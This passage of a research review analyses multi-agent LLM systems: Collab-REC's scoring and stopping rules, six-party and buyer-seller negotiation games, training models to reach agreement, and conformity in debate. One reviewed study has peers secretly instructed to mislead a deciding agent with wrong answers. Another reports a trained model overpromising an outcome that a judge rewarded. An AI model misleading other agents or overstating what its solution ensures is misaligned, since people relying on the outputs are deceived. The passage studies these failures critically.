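These settings partly determine that average. Hardly any run can end before round three, and a run whose score last improved in round two will end in round four. Banerjee and colleagues have better evidence from twenty-round runs with Claude, Olmo and the smaller Gemma, where the score also levelled off early. Stopping then saves a lot of computation. With Gemini under aggressive rejection, requests took an average of 134 seconds with ten rounds and 60 seconds with four.

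Early stopping scored higher than ten rounds for every model under both policies. The comparison somewhat favors early stopping, because it uses the reported score to decide when to stop. A run that reaches a perfect score stops and keeps it, while a ten-round run has to continue and may lose it.

The rule for stalled scores can return an offer that scored lower than an earlier one. Suppose the first four offers score 0.60, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.62. The process stops at round four and, by the published definition, returns the fourth offer, although the second scored higher. This is consistent with Claude's list doing worse than after one round in 14 percent of requests.

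A real travel service could use the same rule, because the moderator needs only the filters and the catalogue to calculate the score. The comparison cannot show that the early-stopped lists are better in any other way. Stopping every run at round four would separate the effect of a short run from the effect of choosing when to stop. Asking travellers to rate the lists would provide a measure that the stopping rule doesn't use.

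The ten-round scores are disappointing even compared with the one-round baseline. Under aggressive rejection, only Claude and Olmo score clearly higher after ten rounds than after one. Gemini and both Gemma models finish within 0.001 of their one-round scores, and GPT-OSS finishes 0.015 below its own.

Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the later rounds add churn. Another possible cause is that the system runs out of suitable cities. On average, only 11 cities in the catalogue match a SynthTRIPs request, and the system has to list ten. Rejection is permanent, so rejecting even a few of those 11 forces the system to list cities that don't match. The scores fit this explanation. Aggressive rejection scores higher than majority rejection for all six models with early stopping, but lower for all six after ten rounds. Counting the matching cities still available in each round would test the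 explanation directly.

### Spreading recommendations over more cities

Banerjee and colleagues also measured whether the system keeps recommending the same few cities. Coverage is the share of the catalogue that appears in at least one list. The Gini index measures how unevenly the recommendations are distributed, from 0 if every city appears equally often to close to 1 if a few cities receive almost all of them.

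With Claude and aggressive rejection, the Gini index fell from 0.71 for the single agent to 0.65 with early stopping and 0.64 after ten rounds. Coverage rose from 66 to 81.5 percent. With early stopping, the other models had Gini values between 0.63 and 0.67 and coverage between 70 and 80 percent. Coverage fell from 81.5 to 80 percent for GPT-OSS and from 100 to 77 percent for Olmo, though Olmo's baseline benefits from those very long lists.

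A single round did little to reduce concentration. Claude's Gini index fell from 0.71 to 0.69, while those of Gemini, Olmo and the smaller Gemma rose. Most of the change came once the agents began revising their lists and the moderator began rejecting cities. Some of that change is mechanical, because the system has to replace a rejected city with another one. Accordingly, aggressive rejection gave a lower Gini index than majority rejection for every model with early stopping, although its effect on coverage was mixed. Majority rejection produced steadier lists. Under both policies, the agents' reliability dipped in rounds two and three and typically passed 0.90 by round ten.

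The Gini index and coverage are poor measures of compromise because both pool the recommendations from all 900 requests. Both would stay exactly the same if each traveller received another traveller's list, even if someone who wanted a quiet town got ten capitals.

A lower Gini index is not always an improvement either. A third of the requests are for low-tier cities, which are scarce, so a system that followed the popularity filters perfectly would recommend each of those cities more often than others. Even if it spread its recommendations evenly within each tier, its Gini index would be about 0.32. Random lists score 0.08, which is too even to match what these travellers requested.

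### A fixed list that scores higher

The baseline that always returns the ten most popular cities scores 0.676, higher than any version of Collab-REC. The closest is the Olmo version, at 0.666. Banerjee and colleagues describe the baseline's score as high "by construction" and point out that it ignores personalisation. The baseline scores well because the cities it returns for every request still satisfy most of the filters the score depends on.

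The filters are unevenly divided between the objectives:

| Class of request | Personalisation filters | Popularity filters | Sustainability filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Hard | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Sustainable | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Share of the average score** | **64%** | **28%** | **8%** |

The last row follows from the design, because each class supplies a third of the requests and every filter within a request counts equally. Two thirds of the requests have no sustainability filter, so their scores don't directly measure sustainability. A system could go from satisfying every sustainability filter to satisfying none and lose only 0.083 from its average score.

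The most-popular list has the highest average score in the experiment, 0.676, even though it fails one objective completely on two-thirds of the requests. It contains only high-tier cities, so it never meets the popularity filter on the 600 requests that ask for a low or medium tier. To reach 0.676, it must satisfy about 81 percent of the remaining filters across all requests, weighted as in the score. Famous cities probably do well on these because their museums, restaurants and nightlife match almost any interest.

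This doesn't make Collab-REC worse than a fixed list of capitals. Its lists are far more varied, and they may match the popularity filter much more often, although we can't tell from the main score. Claude's score of 0.657 is consistent with satisfying the popularity filter 90 percent of the time and the other filters 56 percent of the time, but it is equally consistent with 30 percent and 79 percent.

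The same thing can happen within a single request. Suppose a traveller sets five filters, one more than any request in the experiment, and two systems each return ten cities:

| Filter | Objective | Cities that match, list A | Cities that match, list B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low budget | Personalisation | 10 | 7 |
| September | Personalisation | 10 | 7 |
| Museums | Personalisation | 10 | 7 |
| Walkable | Sustainability | 10 | 7 |
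| Little visited | Popularity | 0 | 7 |
| **Score** | | **0.80** | **0.70** |

List A scores higher, even though it includes no little-visited cities. List B meets 70 percent of each objective's requirements, so it is clearly the better compromise by the definition used here. The score adds up results across filters, and personalisation has three filters while each of the other objectives has one, so gains in personalisation count three times as much.

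### What the agents' own scores can tell us

Banerjee and colleagues publish a separate curve for each of the three agents, showing how well the agent's list matches its own filters from round to round. The scores rise quickly at first and flatten by about round five, which is evidence that the agents can revise their lists without abandoning their filters.

However, the traveller receives the moderator's merged list, and an agent's list can match its filters perfectly even if few of its cities get into the offer. The seven-city rule limits the gap between an agent's success and the offer's score on the same filters to 0.3, because an agent that obeys the rule submits a list that differs from the previous offer by at most three cities. If a popularity agent that obeys the rule has a success of 0.8, between five and ten of the offered cities were in the right tier.

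That rules out a total loss in this case, but the range is wide, and the curves are averages over many requests. An average of 0.8 could come from scores near 0.8 on every request, or from perfect scores on most requests and zeros on the rest. The sustainability curve is the hardest to interpret because the sustainability agent has no filters to be scored against on 600 requests.

### The ablation and the case for a hand-set rule

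Banerjee and colleagues tested which parts of the moderator's formula matter by removing them one at a time. They ran Gemini and Olmo on 150 requests, with aggressive rejection and at most five rounds. Gemini's results hardly changed. Without the success term, Olmo's score fell from 0.65 to 0.63 and its reliability from 0.63 to 0.59. Without the reliability term, Olmo's reliability fell to 0.48. Removing the penalty for invalid cities made almost no difference, probably because invalid proposals were already rare. With Gemini under aggressive rejection, they made up about 0.2 percent of proposals in the first round and almost none after that.

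Banerjee and colleagues say that removing the reliability term slightly reduced diversity, because Olmo's Gini index fell from the default of 0.59 to 0.54. But a lower Gini index means less concentrated recommendations, so this change would be an improvement in diversity.

The ablation shows that the average score doesn't depend much on the exact formula. It doesn't test whether each agent has any influence, because every run included all three. Rerunning the system without the sustainability agent would tell us more about that.

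Banerjee and colleagues gave the formula's three terms equal weight to keep the rule easy to interpret and to avoid tuning it on the requests they used for evaluation. They write that a language model might give more nuanced feedback as moderator but would cost more to run, and that a fixed rule lets people inspect the trade-offs, including the rejected cities and the score for each objective.

This is a good reason to make the result checkable, but it doesn't show that equal weights are fair. Banerjee and colleagues list the hand-set formula among their limitations, along with the closed catalogue, synthetic requests, sensitivity to prompts and the resources that repeated rounds use. They propose learning the weights from data in future work. The choice of target would then matter more, because weights trained to raise the current score would favour the objective with the most filters.

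### Measuring each objective's shortfall

Testing the claim of balance requires a score for each objective on each final list. For personalisation, the score would be the share of the budget, month and interest filters that the ten cities satisfy. The shortfall on an objective would be the gap between the list's score and the best score that any ten cities in the catalogue could achieve. If only six cities in the catalogue pass a popularity filter, the best possible score is 0.6, so a list with three of them scores 0.3 and has a shortfall of 0.3.

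Most requests have no filter for sustainability, so scoring it requires an extra decision. The catalogue already has data on walkability, air quality and seasonal crowding, which the experimenters could use to score every list. They would have to state how much each measure counts, which would make this value judgment visible to readers.

Collab-REC should report its results for each request, or report the share of requests on which some objective has a large shortfall. An average for each objective would help, but it could still hide the travellers whose lists did not meet one objective at all. Searching the catalogue for a list whose largest shortfall is smaller could also show how much worse that list does on the other objectives.

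If the logs still exist, all of this can be done without running the language models again, because the moderator records the collective offer after every round and the filters and city data are public. The same calculation should cover the baselines. On the 600 requests for less popular cities, the most-popular list would have the largest possible popularity shortfall, and comparing Collab-REC's shortfall with that maximum would show how much its negotiation had gained for the popularity objective.

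## Agents that bargain over a shared deal

Unlike the agents in Collab-REC, agents that bargain directly can trade one concession for another, and they can also finish without a deal.

In negotiation, "logrolling" means giving way on issues that matter less to you in return for gains on issues that matter more. In an example from *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025), two LLM agents divide three books, one hat and two balls. The first values each book and ball at 2 points and the hat at nothing. The second values the hat at 6 points, each ball at 2 and the books at nothing. If the first takes the books, the second takes the hat and each takes a ball, both get 8 of a possible 10 points. Any book given to the second agent instead would lower the first agent's score without raising the second's.

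Haggling over a single price leaves no room for such trades, because one side's gain is the other's loss, so some experiments have agents negotiate several issues at once. *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026) describes a job negotiation over terms such as salary, signing bonus, vacation days and start date, where the hiring manager and the candidate each have a private payoff table.

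### Six parties and a sports complex

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts a classroom negotiation exercise into a larger game. In one version, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports complex in Aberdeen. It negotiates with a government ministry that would help pay for the project, the city's governor, a local workers' union, neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists, and an environmental group, the Green Alliance.

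The parties have to settle five issues: the government grant, the location (offshore, onshore or mixed), the level of environmental protection, the compensation for neighbouring cities and the union's share of the jobs. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

Each agent has a minimum acceptable score and a secret score sheet on which the best possible deal is worth 100 points. The Green Alliance gets up to 55 points for environmental protection, up to 45 for location and nothing for the other issues, and its minimum is 50. If the talks fail, each party receives its minimum score.

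Eventix opens by proposing its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns, four each, supporting earlier proposals or making new ones. Each agent sees only the six most recent messages and can reason in a private scratchpad. Eventix then proposes a final deal, which passes if it meets the minimums of at least five parties, including Eventix and the ministry.

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran the game 20 times per experiment, with the same model playing all six parties:

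| Model | Final deal passed | Final deal met all six minimums |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81% | 33% |
| Llama 2 70B | 76% | 19% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 17% |
| Llama 3 70B | 60% | 21% |
| Llama 2 13B | 57% | 10% |
| Gemini Pro | 45% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 20% | 8% |

These models are long out of date, but the gap between the two columns matters for any model. GPT-4's agents reached a deal in 81 percent of games, but in 48 percent of games the deal left a party worse off than if the talks had failed. That is well over half of the deals. Agents also found it harder to satisfy everyone as the number of parties grew. With three parties, GPT-4 did so in 90 percent of games.

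### What a minimum score protects

A minimum score protects a party only if the deal cannot pass without that party. Eventix and the ministry have this protection, but a deal can pass even if it falls below the minimum of any one of the other four parties.

The published score sheets show which party is most at risk of falling below its minimum. Of the 720 deals, 12 meet all six minimums and 43 leave exactly one party short, matching the totals that Abdelnabi and colleagues give. The party left short is the Green Alliance in 20 of those 43 deals, the union in 15, the neighbouring cities in 8 and the governor in none. The governor has the lowest minimum and wants much the same things as Eventix.

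A party whose minimum is met may still get very little beyond it. The three deals below all include a £1.5 billion grant, £200 million in compensation and equal numbers of union and non-union jobs. The first two include measures to improve the environment, while the third only preserves the local seal and whale populations. The numbers in brackets are each party's gain over its minimum.

| Party | Minimum | Offshore, enhanced | Mixed, enhanced | Mixed, preserved |
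|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 55 | 63 (+8) | 57 (+2) | 64 (+9) |
| Ministry | 65 | 70 (+5) | 81 (+16) | 76 (+11) |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 44 (+13) | 48 (+17) | 48 (+17) |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 55 (+5) | 77 (+27) | **47 (−3)** |
| Governor | 30 | 60 (+30) | 54 (+24) | 62 (+32) |
| Union | 50 | 66 (+16) | 71 (+21) | 71 (+21) |

The first two deals both meet every party's minimum, so the minimums can't be used to choose between them, but the Green Alliance gains 5 points from one and 27 from the other. The mixed-location deal has a higher total gain (107 against 77) and a higher Nash product of the gains. The offshore deal is better under least misery, applied to the gains, because the mixed deal leaves Eventix only 2 points above its minimum. Eventix, which makes the final proposal, gains more from the offshore deal.

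The third deal passes too, although the Green Alliance would be better off with no deal. Eventix's one reason to avoid such deals is a 10-point bonus it gets if all the other parties agree. If Eventix knew everyone's scores, its best deal without the bonus would be worth 77 points and would leave the Green Alliance at 47. Its best unanimous deal, which differs only in enhancing the environment, would be worth 70 points to Eventix, or 80 with the bonus, and would give the Green Alliance 77. In this game, a small bonus for the most powerful party does more for the environmental objective than the environmental party's own minimum score.

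A trade between some parties can also leave another worse off. Starting from the mixed, enhanced deal, suppose Eventix gives the union two jobs for every one that goes to other workers, and in return the union backs cutting the compensation to £100 million. Eventix loses 5 points on jobs and gets 5 back on compensation. The union gains 12 points and the governor 9. The neighbouring cities lose 13, which leaves them 4 points above their minimum. All six parties still meet their minimums, so here the minimum limits how much the cities can lose in a trade between others but does not prevent the loss.

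### How much of the agreement came from bargaining

Some of the willingness to compromise came from the prompts. In the standard version, they instruct every agent before each turn to "Aim for a balanced agreement considering all parties' interests" and to accommodate what others want. The prompts also state that any deal above an agent's minimum is better than none. Concessions made under such instructions are weak evidence of persuasion, as with Collab-REC's seven-city rule.

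García, Hájková and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* that the program casts the final vote for the agents, accepting on behalf of any party whose minimum the deal meets. The other five agents can affect the result only by persuading Eventix to propose a different deal.

García and colleagues tested whether that persuasion was necessary. They had Eventix propose a final deal without hearing from anyone, using only its own instructions and the public description of the game. In many scenarios this did about as well as the full negotiation. A language model can infer a good deal about what each party wants from names such as "Environmental League" and the descriptions of the issues. Consistent with this, Abdelnabi and colleagues found that GPT-4's success rate fell from 81 to 60 percent when they removed the instruction to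 think about what others might prefer.

A program with all six score sheets could do even better, since it can quickly check 720 deals and find every worthwhile trade. Bargaining is therefore more clearly useful when the parties cannot or will not reveal their scores, or when nobody can guess them from the parties' names.

García and colleagues also measured inequality between the parties with the Gini index. It was low for GPT-4o mini, between 0.11 and 0.15 depending on the prompt. However, the index depends on what counts as zero for each party. Applied to the raw scores in the table above, it is 0.11 for the mixed, enhanced deal and 0.10 for the mixed, preserved deal, so the deal that fails the Green Alliance looks slightly more equal. Applied to the gains over the minimums, it is 0.24 for the enhanced deal and 0.42 for the preserved deal, so the preserved deal looks less equal. Gains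 are the better basis here, because a party that receives its minimum has gained nothing from the deal.

### Selfish agents and bad agreements

Abdelnabi and colleagues also told some agents to maximise their own scores while the rest stayed cooperative. GPT-4's success rate fell from 81 percent to 57 percent when the environmental party was selfish, to 65 percent when two parties that stood to benefit from the project were selfish, and to 27 percent when the company proposing the project was selfish. The drop was largest with the selfish company because it writes the final deal.

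With a selfish environmental party, the share of deals that met all six minimums fell only slightly, from 33 to 30 percent. Nearly all of the net drop in agreements was in deals that gave at least one party less than its minimum. With so few runs this could be chance, but it suggests that a lower agreement rate isn't necessarily a worse result.

Selfish agents sometimes benefited from their selfishness, and in one session the parties settled on a deal that gave the selfish agent its highest possible score. In one transcript, a selfish environmental agent offered to back the others on jobs, the grant and compensation if they would back it on the environment. It gave up nothing by offering this, because those three issues don't affect its score. In another game, Eventix conceded so much that it considered a deal worth 49 points to itself, below its minimum of 55, and justified the deal by counting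 the unanimity bonus it hoped to receive.

*Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) uses a newer version of the game in which agents cast real votes. Five parties negotiate, a deal needs four votes to pass, and one party secretly tries to prevent any agreement. Each agent decides for itself whether to accept, so it can vote for a deal worth less than its own minimum.

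| Model | Games that ended in agreement | Agreements with a below-minimum acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini, no reasoning | 99.5% | 67.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini, reasoning | 95.5% | 14.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, reasoning | 94.5% | 0.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | 66.5% | 45.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning | 47.0% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | 41.5% | 0.0% |

"Reasoning" here means the model works through the problem at length before it answers. The model that agreed most often was also the most likely to accept deals it should have refused. A minimum stated only in the prompt protects an agent only if the agent checks offers against it. DeepSeek's result shows that a model can agree often and still respect its minimum.

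Sarker and colleagues also had each agent keep a trust score for every other agent across games. The agents identified the saboteur within a few games, but the agreement rate rose only when their prompts explained how to use the scores, and then by up to 23 percentage points.

### Bargaining with private information

It is hard to tell how well the agents in these games should have done, because there is no agreed account of how perfectly rational players would behave. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) uses a simpler problem for which economists have worked out such an account. A seller and a buyer negotiate how many units the buyer will order and how much it will pay in total. The buyer knows whether demand will be high or low, while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. They alternate offers for at most ten rounds, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

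The quantity mostly determines the joint profit, and the payment divides it. Each unit costs $30 to make and sells for $60. If demand is high, and normally distributed with a mean of 80 units and a standard deviation of 10, the best order is 80 units and the expected joint profit is about $2,160. A payment of $3,480 splits that evenly, while a payment of $3,000 gives the buyer about $1,560 and the seller $600.

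Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 main runs, where each model bargained with a copy of itself, the agents agreed 98.9 percent of the time, realised 95.4 percent of the possible joint profit, and took 2.98 rounds on average. The benchmark is a Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium, in which each side does the best it can given its beliefs and revises those beliefs based on the other's offers. Players who followed it would always agree, in 1.25 rounds on average.

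Whether the extra rounds matter depends on how much delay reduces the value of a deal. The prompts give each side a discount factor, and a factor of 0.9, for instance, cuts that value by a tenth with each further round. After discounting, the agents realised 66.2 percent of the possible profit, compared with 96.4 percent for the benchmark. A round between two programs can take seconds, so Liang and Xu treat the agents' figure as a stress test rather than an estimate of real losses.

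Conversation helped the agents only a little. When Liang and Xu restricted them to numerical offers, the agreement rate fell to 96.4 percent and the share of profit realised fell to 92.8 percent.

The agents divided the profit more evenly than rational players would. When the seller could wait and the buyer couldn't, rational play would have given the buyer about 13 percent of the profit, but the LLM buyers got 40 percent. When the buyer was the patient one, rational play would have given it about 91 percent, but the LLM buyers got 71 percent. The agents could have been acting from a sense of fairness, or they could equally have failed to exploit a strong position, and we can't tell which from the split alone.

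Results also varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. When models bargained with their own copies, the buyer's share averaged 40 percent for OpenAI's models, 50 percent for Google's and 70 percent for Alibaba's. With Alibaba's Qwen3-Max on both sides, the buyer took 91 percent. Giving every agent the same model, as Collab-REC does, therefore does not guarantee an even outcome, because a model may bargain harder in one role than in another.

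As in the voting game, weaker models accepted deals they were instructed to refuse. In the lowest of three capability tiers, 19.2 percent of negotiations ended in a deal that lost money for one side, compared with 0.6 percent in the middle tier and none in the top one. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for the weaker models, which would enforce the minimum in code rather than in the prompt.

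### Training agents to reach agreement

The agents described so far had no extra training in bargaining. Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Negotiate*, trained Qwen3-14B to resolve conflicts by having it argue with a copy of itself. The training used 1,100 invented dilemmas and 25 pairs of opposed personas, such as one that wants the cheapest option and one that wants premium quality. The two copies talk for up to seven turns, and then one of them writes up the solution.

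A second language model, GPT-4o mini, first judges whether the agents have agreed on a single concrete plan. Vague principles do not count, and neither does one agent giving in unwillingly. If the agents have agreed, the judge scores the written solution from 0 to 5 for "Collective Agency", a goal that combines knowledge, benevolence, power and vitality. Otherwise, the reward is zero.

The training method compares eight conversations about the same dilemma. It makes the model more likely to produce the kind of dialogue that scored above the group's average and less likely to produce the kind that scored below:

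adjustment = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose six conversations score 4, one reaches a poor agreement that scores 2, and one ends without agreement. The adjustments are about +0.5, −0.9 and −2.3, respectively. The model learns to avoid ending without agreement much more strongly than it learns to avoid a poor agreement, even if the agent that held out had good reason to. The training therefore rewards agreement itself, although the score is for the content of the solution.

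The judge's instructions also discourage compromise in the sense used here. They include the line "Reward synthesis, not balance-by-compromise" and describe compromise as a result in which everyone loses a little. A synthesis that fully serves both sides is better when one exists, but many real conflicts have no such solution, and a judge that looks for one may favour answers that only claim to have found it.

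In one published example of this risk, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. One persona prioritises confidentiality and the other prioritises justice for the prisoner. The trained model's answer is to guide the client toward confessing voluntarily, with the claim that this "ensures the innocent person is exonerated". That isn't ensured, because the client may refuse, and the therapist would then face the original dilemma. The evaluating model, GPT-5.2, preferred this answer to the untrained model's, which it criticised for overpromising that the prisoner would be cleared.

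During training, the agreement rate on test dilemmas rose from about 91 to 97 percent, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's conflict resolution to the original's in 57 percent of comparisons when the models always chose their most likely next word, and in 63 percent when they sampled with some randomness. The first figure varied by about 10 points between runs, so it is weak evidence of improvement. A version trained on Collective Agency without negotiation did worse than the original at resolving conflicts, winning about 40 percent of comparisons. Practice at negotiating may therefore have helped, but Anantaprayoon and colleagues did not test whether the gain came from the dialogue or from exposure to dilemmas and opposed personas.

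The reward is also noisy. When GPT-5.2 rescored 100 of the conversations using the same instructions, its score matched GPT-4o mini's in 28 percent of cases, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.24. The average GPT-5.2 score still rose with each step up in GPT-4o mini's, and Anantaprayoon and colleagues argue that this is enough because their method needs only the ranking. But with a correlation this low, the two judges would often rank individual conversations differently.

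Anantaprayoon and colleagues acknowledge that faster agreement may reflect "premature compromise", and they suggest measuring how well each solution satisfies both agents' objectives. Private score sheets and minimums like those in the Aberdeen game would provide such a measure. The reward would also have to change, because an agent is right to walk away from a deal below its minimum but currently scores zero for doing so.

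## Agents that see one another's answers

In multi-agent debate, a simpler design than bargaining, each agent sees the others' current answers, sometimes with their reasons, and may revise its own. After some rounds, the system checks whether the answers match or counts how many agents gave each one. Unlike bargaining agents, which can refuse an offer, these agents usually have no minimum scores, so the influence of an agent that disagrees with the rest depends on whether it keeps its answer and how the system counts.

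### Settling on one number

In *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2023) gave each GPT-3.5 agent a random position between 0 and 100 and told the agents to gather in one place, without suggesting how. In every round, each agent saw the others' positions, wrote a brief explanation and chose a new position.

Most often, the agents moved to the average of all the current positions:

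xᵢ(t + 1) = (x₁(t) + x₂(t) + … + xₙ(t)) / n

Here xᵢ(t) is agent i's position in round t, and n is the number of agents. If every agent can see all the others and follows this rule exactly, they meet after one move. Chen and colleagues ran the task 2,400 times with two, four, six or eight agents. The final position was usually close to the average of the starting positions, and it varied less in larger groups.

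Some agents left their own position out of the average. Three or more agents that do this still converge, because each agent's distance from the overall average is divided by n − 1 in every round. Two agents that do this swap positions every round and never converge, as happened in some runs.

One added sentence in the prompt could determine which agent's number prevailed. When Chen and colleagues described one agent as "extremely stubborn" and its partner as "extremely suggestible", the stubborn agent hardly changed its number and the suggestible one adopted it. Two stubborn agents struggled to agree. In groups of ten, several stubborn agents could split the group into two clusters, while ten suggestible agents usually agreed because they moved to where most of the others were.

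The outcome also depended on which agents could see each other's answers. Three agents converged quickly when each could see the other two's answers, and more slowly when two of them could not see each other's. When one agent could not see the others' answers but they could see its answers, the others ended up at its position.

Averaging gives every agent equal influence only if they all do it. Suppose three agents start at 0, 0 and 90, and the third never moves. If the other two keep averaging all three positions, they move to 30, 50, 63 and 72 and eventually reach 90, so the agent in the minority gets the result it wanted without compromising.

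Mistakes can spread in the same way. In one run, an agent wrongly concluded that the others were all heading for 81 and went there itself, and the rest gradually followed.

Chen and colleagues tested only one model, which is now very old, and they note that other models may use different strategies. Each agent's starting position was also a random number rather than an objective, so the agent gave up nothing by moving. Its willingness to move is therefore weak evidence of how it would treat a goal it had been told to promote.

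### Mean, median and midpoint

Now suppose the numbers are objectives, and each agent is worse off by one point for every unit between the output and its own number. For agents at 0, 0 and 90, three possible outputs compare as follows:

| Output | Sum of distances | Largest distance | Sum of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (median) | **90** | 90 | 8,100 |
| 30 (mean) | 120 | 60 | **5,400** |
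| 45 (halfway between the extremes) | 135 | **45** | 6,075 |

The additive rule yields the median, 0, which gives the two agents at 0 exactly what they want and the third nothing. Least misery yields 45. The mean follows a third rule, minimising the sum of squared distances, so one agent 60 away counts as much as four agents 30 away.

The median is 0 whether the lone agent is at 90 or at 9, so the result does not reflect how much that agent loses. The mean does, but it also rewards exaggeration. If the lone agent's real target is 60, it can raise the mean from 20 to 30 by reporting 90, while the median stays at 0.

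All of these outputs rest on the assumption that an agent is better off the closer the result is to its own number, which is often false. Suppose the number is the location of a hotel on a 90-kilometre road, with a beach at one end and ski slopes at the other. Two agents want to swim every day and one wants to ski, and each accepts only a hotel at its preferred end. A hotel at kilometre 30 or 45 suits nobody, and moving it to either end would satisfy at least one agent without making the others worse off. Splitting the nights between the two ends would be a real compromise, but agents that only exchange and average positions cannot propose it.

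### Choices with no midpoint

When agents must each name one city, such as Paris or Sibiu, an agent that sees the others' choices can only keep its own or switch, because it cannot average two cities. If agents tend to switch to the more popular choice, a slight lead can grow into near-unanimity.

Okawa (2026) studied this process on four tasks in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*. In the simplest, agents chose between the symbols O and I. In another, they chose either Jane or John for jobs such as arranging catering or coordinating security. The two more realistic tasks were investing $10,000 and judging which of two chatbot answers was better. In the investment task, groups of ten agents revised their portfolios over seven rounds after seeing one another's proposals.

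Okawa describes the debates with a spin model, which physicists developed to explain how atoms in a magnet line up with their neighbours. Each agent's choice counts as +1 or −1, and m is the average over the group, so m = 0 is an even split and m = 1 is unanimity. Apart from random noise, the model for identical agents has the form

m(t + 1) = tanh(K × m(t) + b)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps m between −1 and 1. K is the strength of conformity times the number of other agents each one sees, divided by the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. The term b is each agent's own bias, also divided by the temperature.

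The group behaves very differently above and below K = 1. With a small bias of b = 0.05, a starting value of m = 0.05 (a 52.5 to 47.5 percent split) and K = 0.5, the formula settles at m = 0.10 (55 to 45 percent). With the same bias and starting value but K = 2, m rises through 0.15, 0.33, 0.62 and 0.86 and settles at 0.96, where 98 percent of the agents make the same choice. The threshold is sharp in very large groups, but with three to ten agents, random variation makes the change gradual.

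The experiments broadly followed this pattern. At low temperatures, groups settled on a biased answer within one or two rounds. The investment agents concentrated on American companies, and the judges favoured answers written by their own model. Higher temperatures weakened both effects.

However, agents can agree strongly at a low temperature without conforming. Lowering the temperature also increases b, so identical agents with the same bias would give the same answer even if they never saw one another's. In Okawa's formula, an underlying bias of 0.2 at a temperature of 0.1 gives b = 2 and m = 0.96 with no conformity. Growth in bias from one round to the next is better evidence of conformity. When Okawa used changes in bias between rounds to estimate each model's conformity, DeepSeek V3 had the highest value. The GPT models were slightly below zero, so they did not tend to follow the group.

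Mixing models helped. Across a range of artificially added biases, m ended between −0.7 and 0.5 in groups of three copies of the same model, and between −0.5 and 0.2 in mixed groups of three. Collab-REC's agents all run on the same model, which suggests they would be more exposed to a shared bias if they could see one another's lists directly.

Okawa also found that giving agents different temperatures reduced bias and improved performance on the investment and judging tasks. The investment result is weaker. American companies make up more than half of the world's stock-market value, so a portfolio that favours them isn't necessarily biased. The returns also cover only about five weeks.

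### Pressure on an agent that decides for the group

Some systems let one representative agent read the others' opinions and make the final decision. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (Ko, Shin and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily the others can mislead this agent. The representative received answers and arguments from five peers, in random order. The experimenters secretly instructed between zero and five of these peers to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the choice of software tools, and all had a correct answer.

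Most models stayed accurate with one or two misleading peers, but their accuracy fell sharply once three of the five argued for the wrong answer. When all five did, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10 percent of the time. A reasoning model used as the representative was similarly vulnerable.

Following three peers against two can be reasonable. If the peers were honest and made independent mistakes, the majority would be more likely to be right, and the representative had no indication that some of them were lying. Its behavior in another experiment is harder to excuse. With a single misleading peer, the representative became less accurate as that peer's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs. Peers running on more capable models also misled it more.

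When agents' objectives conflict, the same weaknesses could favour whichever agent writes most or has the most allies. Counting proposals in code, as Collab-REC does, removes only the advantage of writing more.

### How many changed answers are conformity

An agent may change its answer simply because somebody asked it again. Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 difficult multiple-choice questions. The analysis covers 1,040 questions on which they disagreed (5,200 answers). Each agent then answered again under three separate conditions: after reconsidering alone, after seeing only the other agents' answers, and after seeing their reasoning too.

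The agents changed 37 percent of their answers when they reconsidered alone and 47 percent when they saw the others' answers. More than half of the answers that changed after agents saw the others' also changed when the agent reconsidered alone. A study that counted every change as conformity would therefore overstate conformity considerably.

Conformity was still common. In 3,277 cases, an agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 29.3 percent of those cases, the agent switched to another agent's answer when it saw the others' choices without any reasons. These switches fit the definition of conformity used here, although another agent's answer is also evidence on a factual question. The switches corrected 349 wrong answers, replaced 295 right answers with wrong ones, and replaced 316 wrong answers with different wrong ones.

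A correct answer had much less effect when only one peer held it. Hao and colleagues constructed sets of four peer answers and varied how many were correct:

| Correct peers out of four | Agent's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

A single correct peer facing three wrong ones raised accuracy by only 8.4 points. Adding a second raised it by 47.2.

The reasoning an agent writes after changing its answer may not explain the change, so a designer cannot rely on it to learn why the agent gave up its position. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) had agents answer before they had written any reasoning of their own. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4 percent of the changes that followed a peer's message already appeared in these early answers, compared with 22.3 percent of the changes an agent made when reflecting alone. Two other models showed smaller gaps in the same direction.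 The agent may still have absorbed a good argument while reading the message, so an early change isn't necessarily blind copying.

Questions of opinion are closer to conflicts between objectives, because they have no correct answer. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three agents, running on newer models such as GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, debated 50 survey questions on political and social issues. Before each reply, the agent was told to be friendly or hostile, or was given no instruction about tone.

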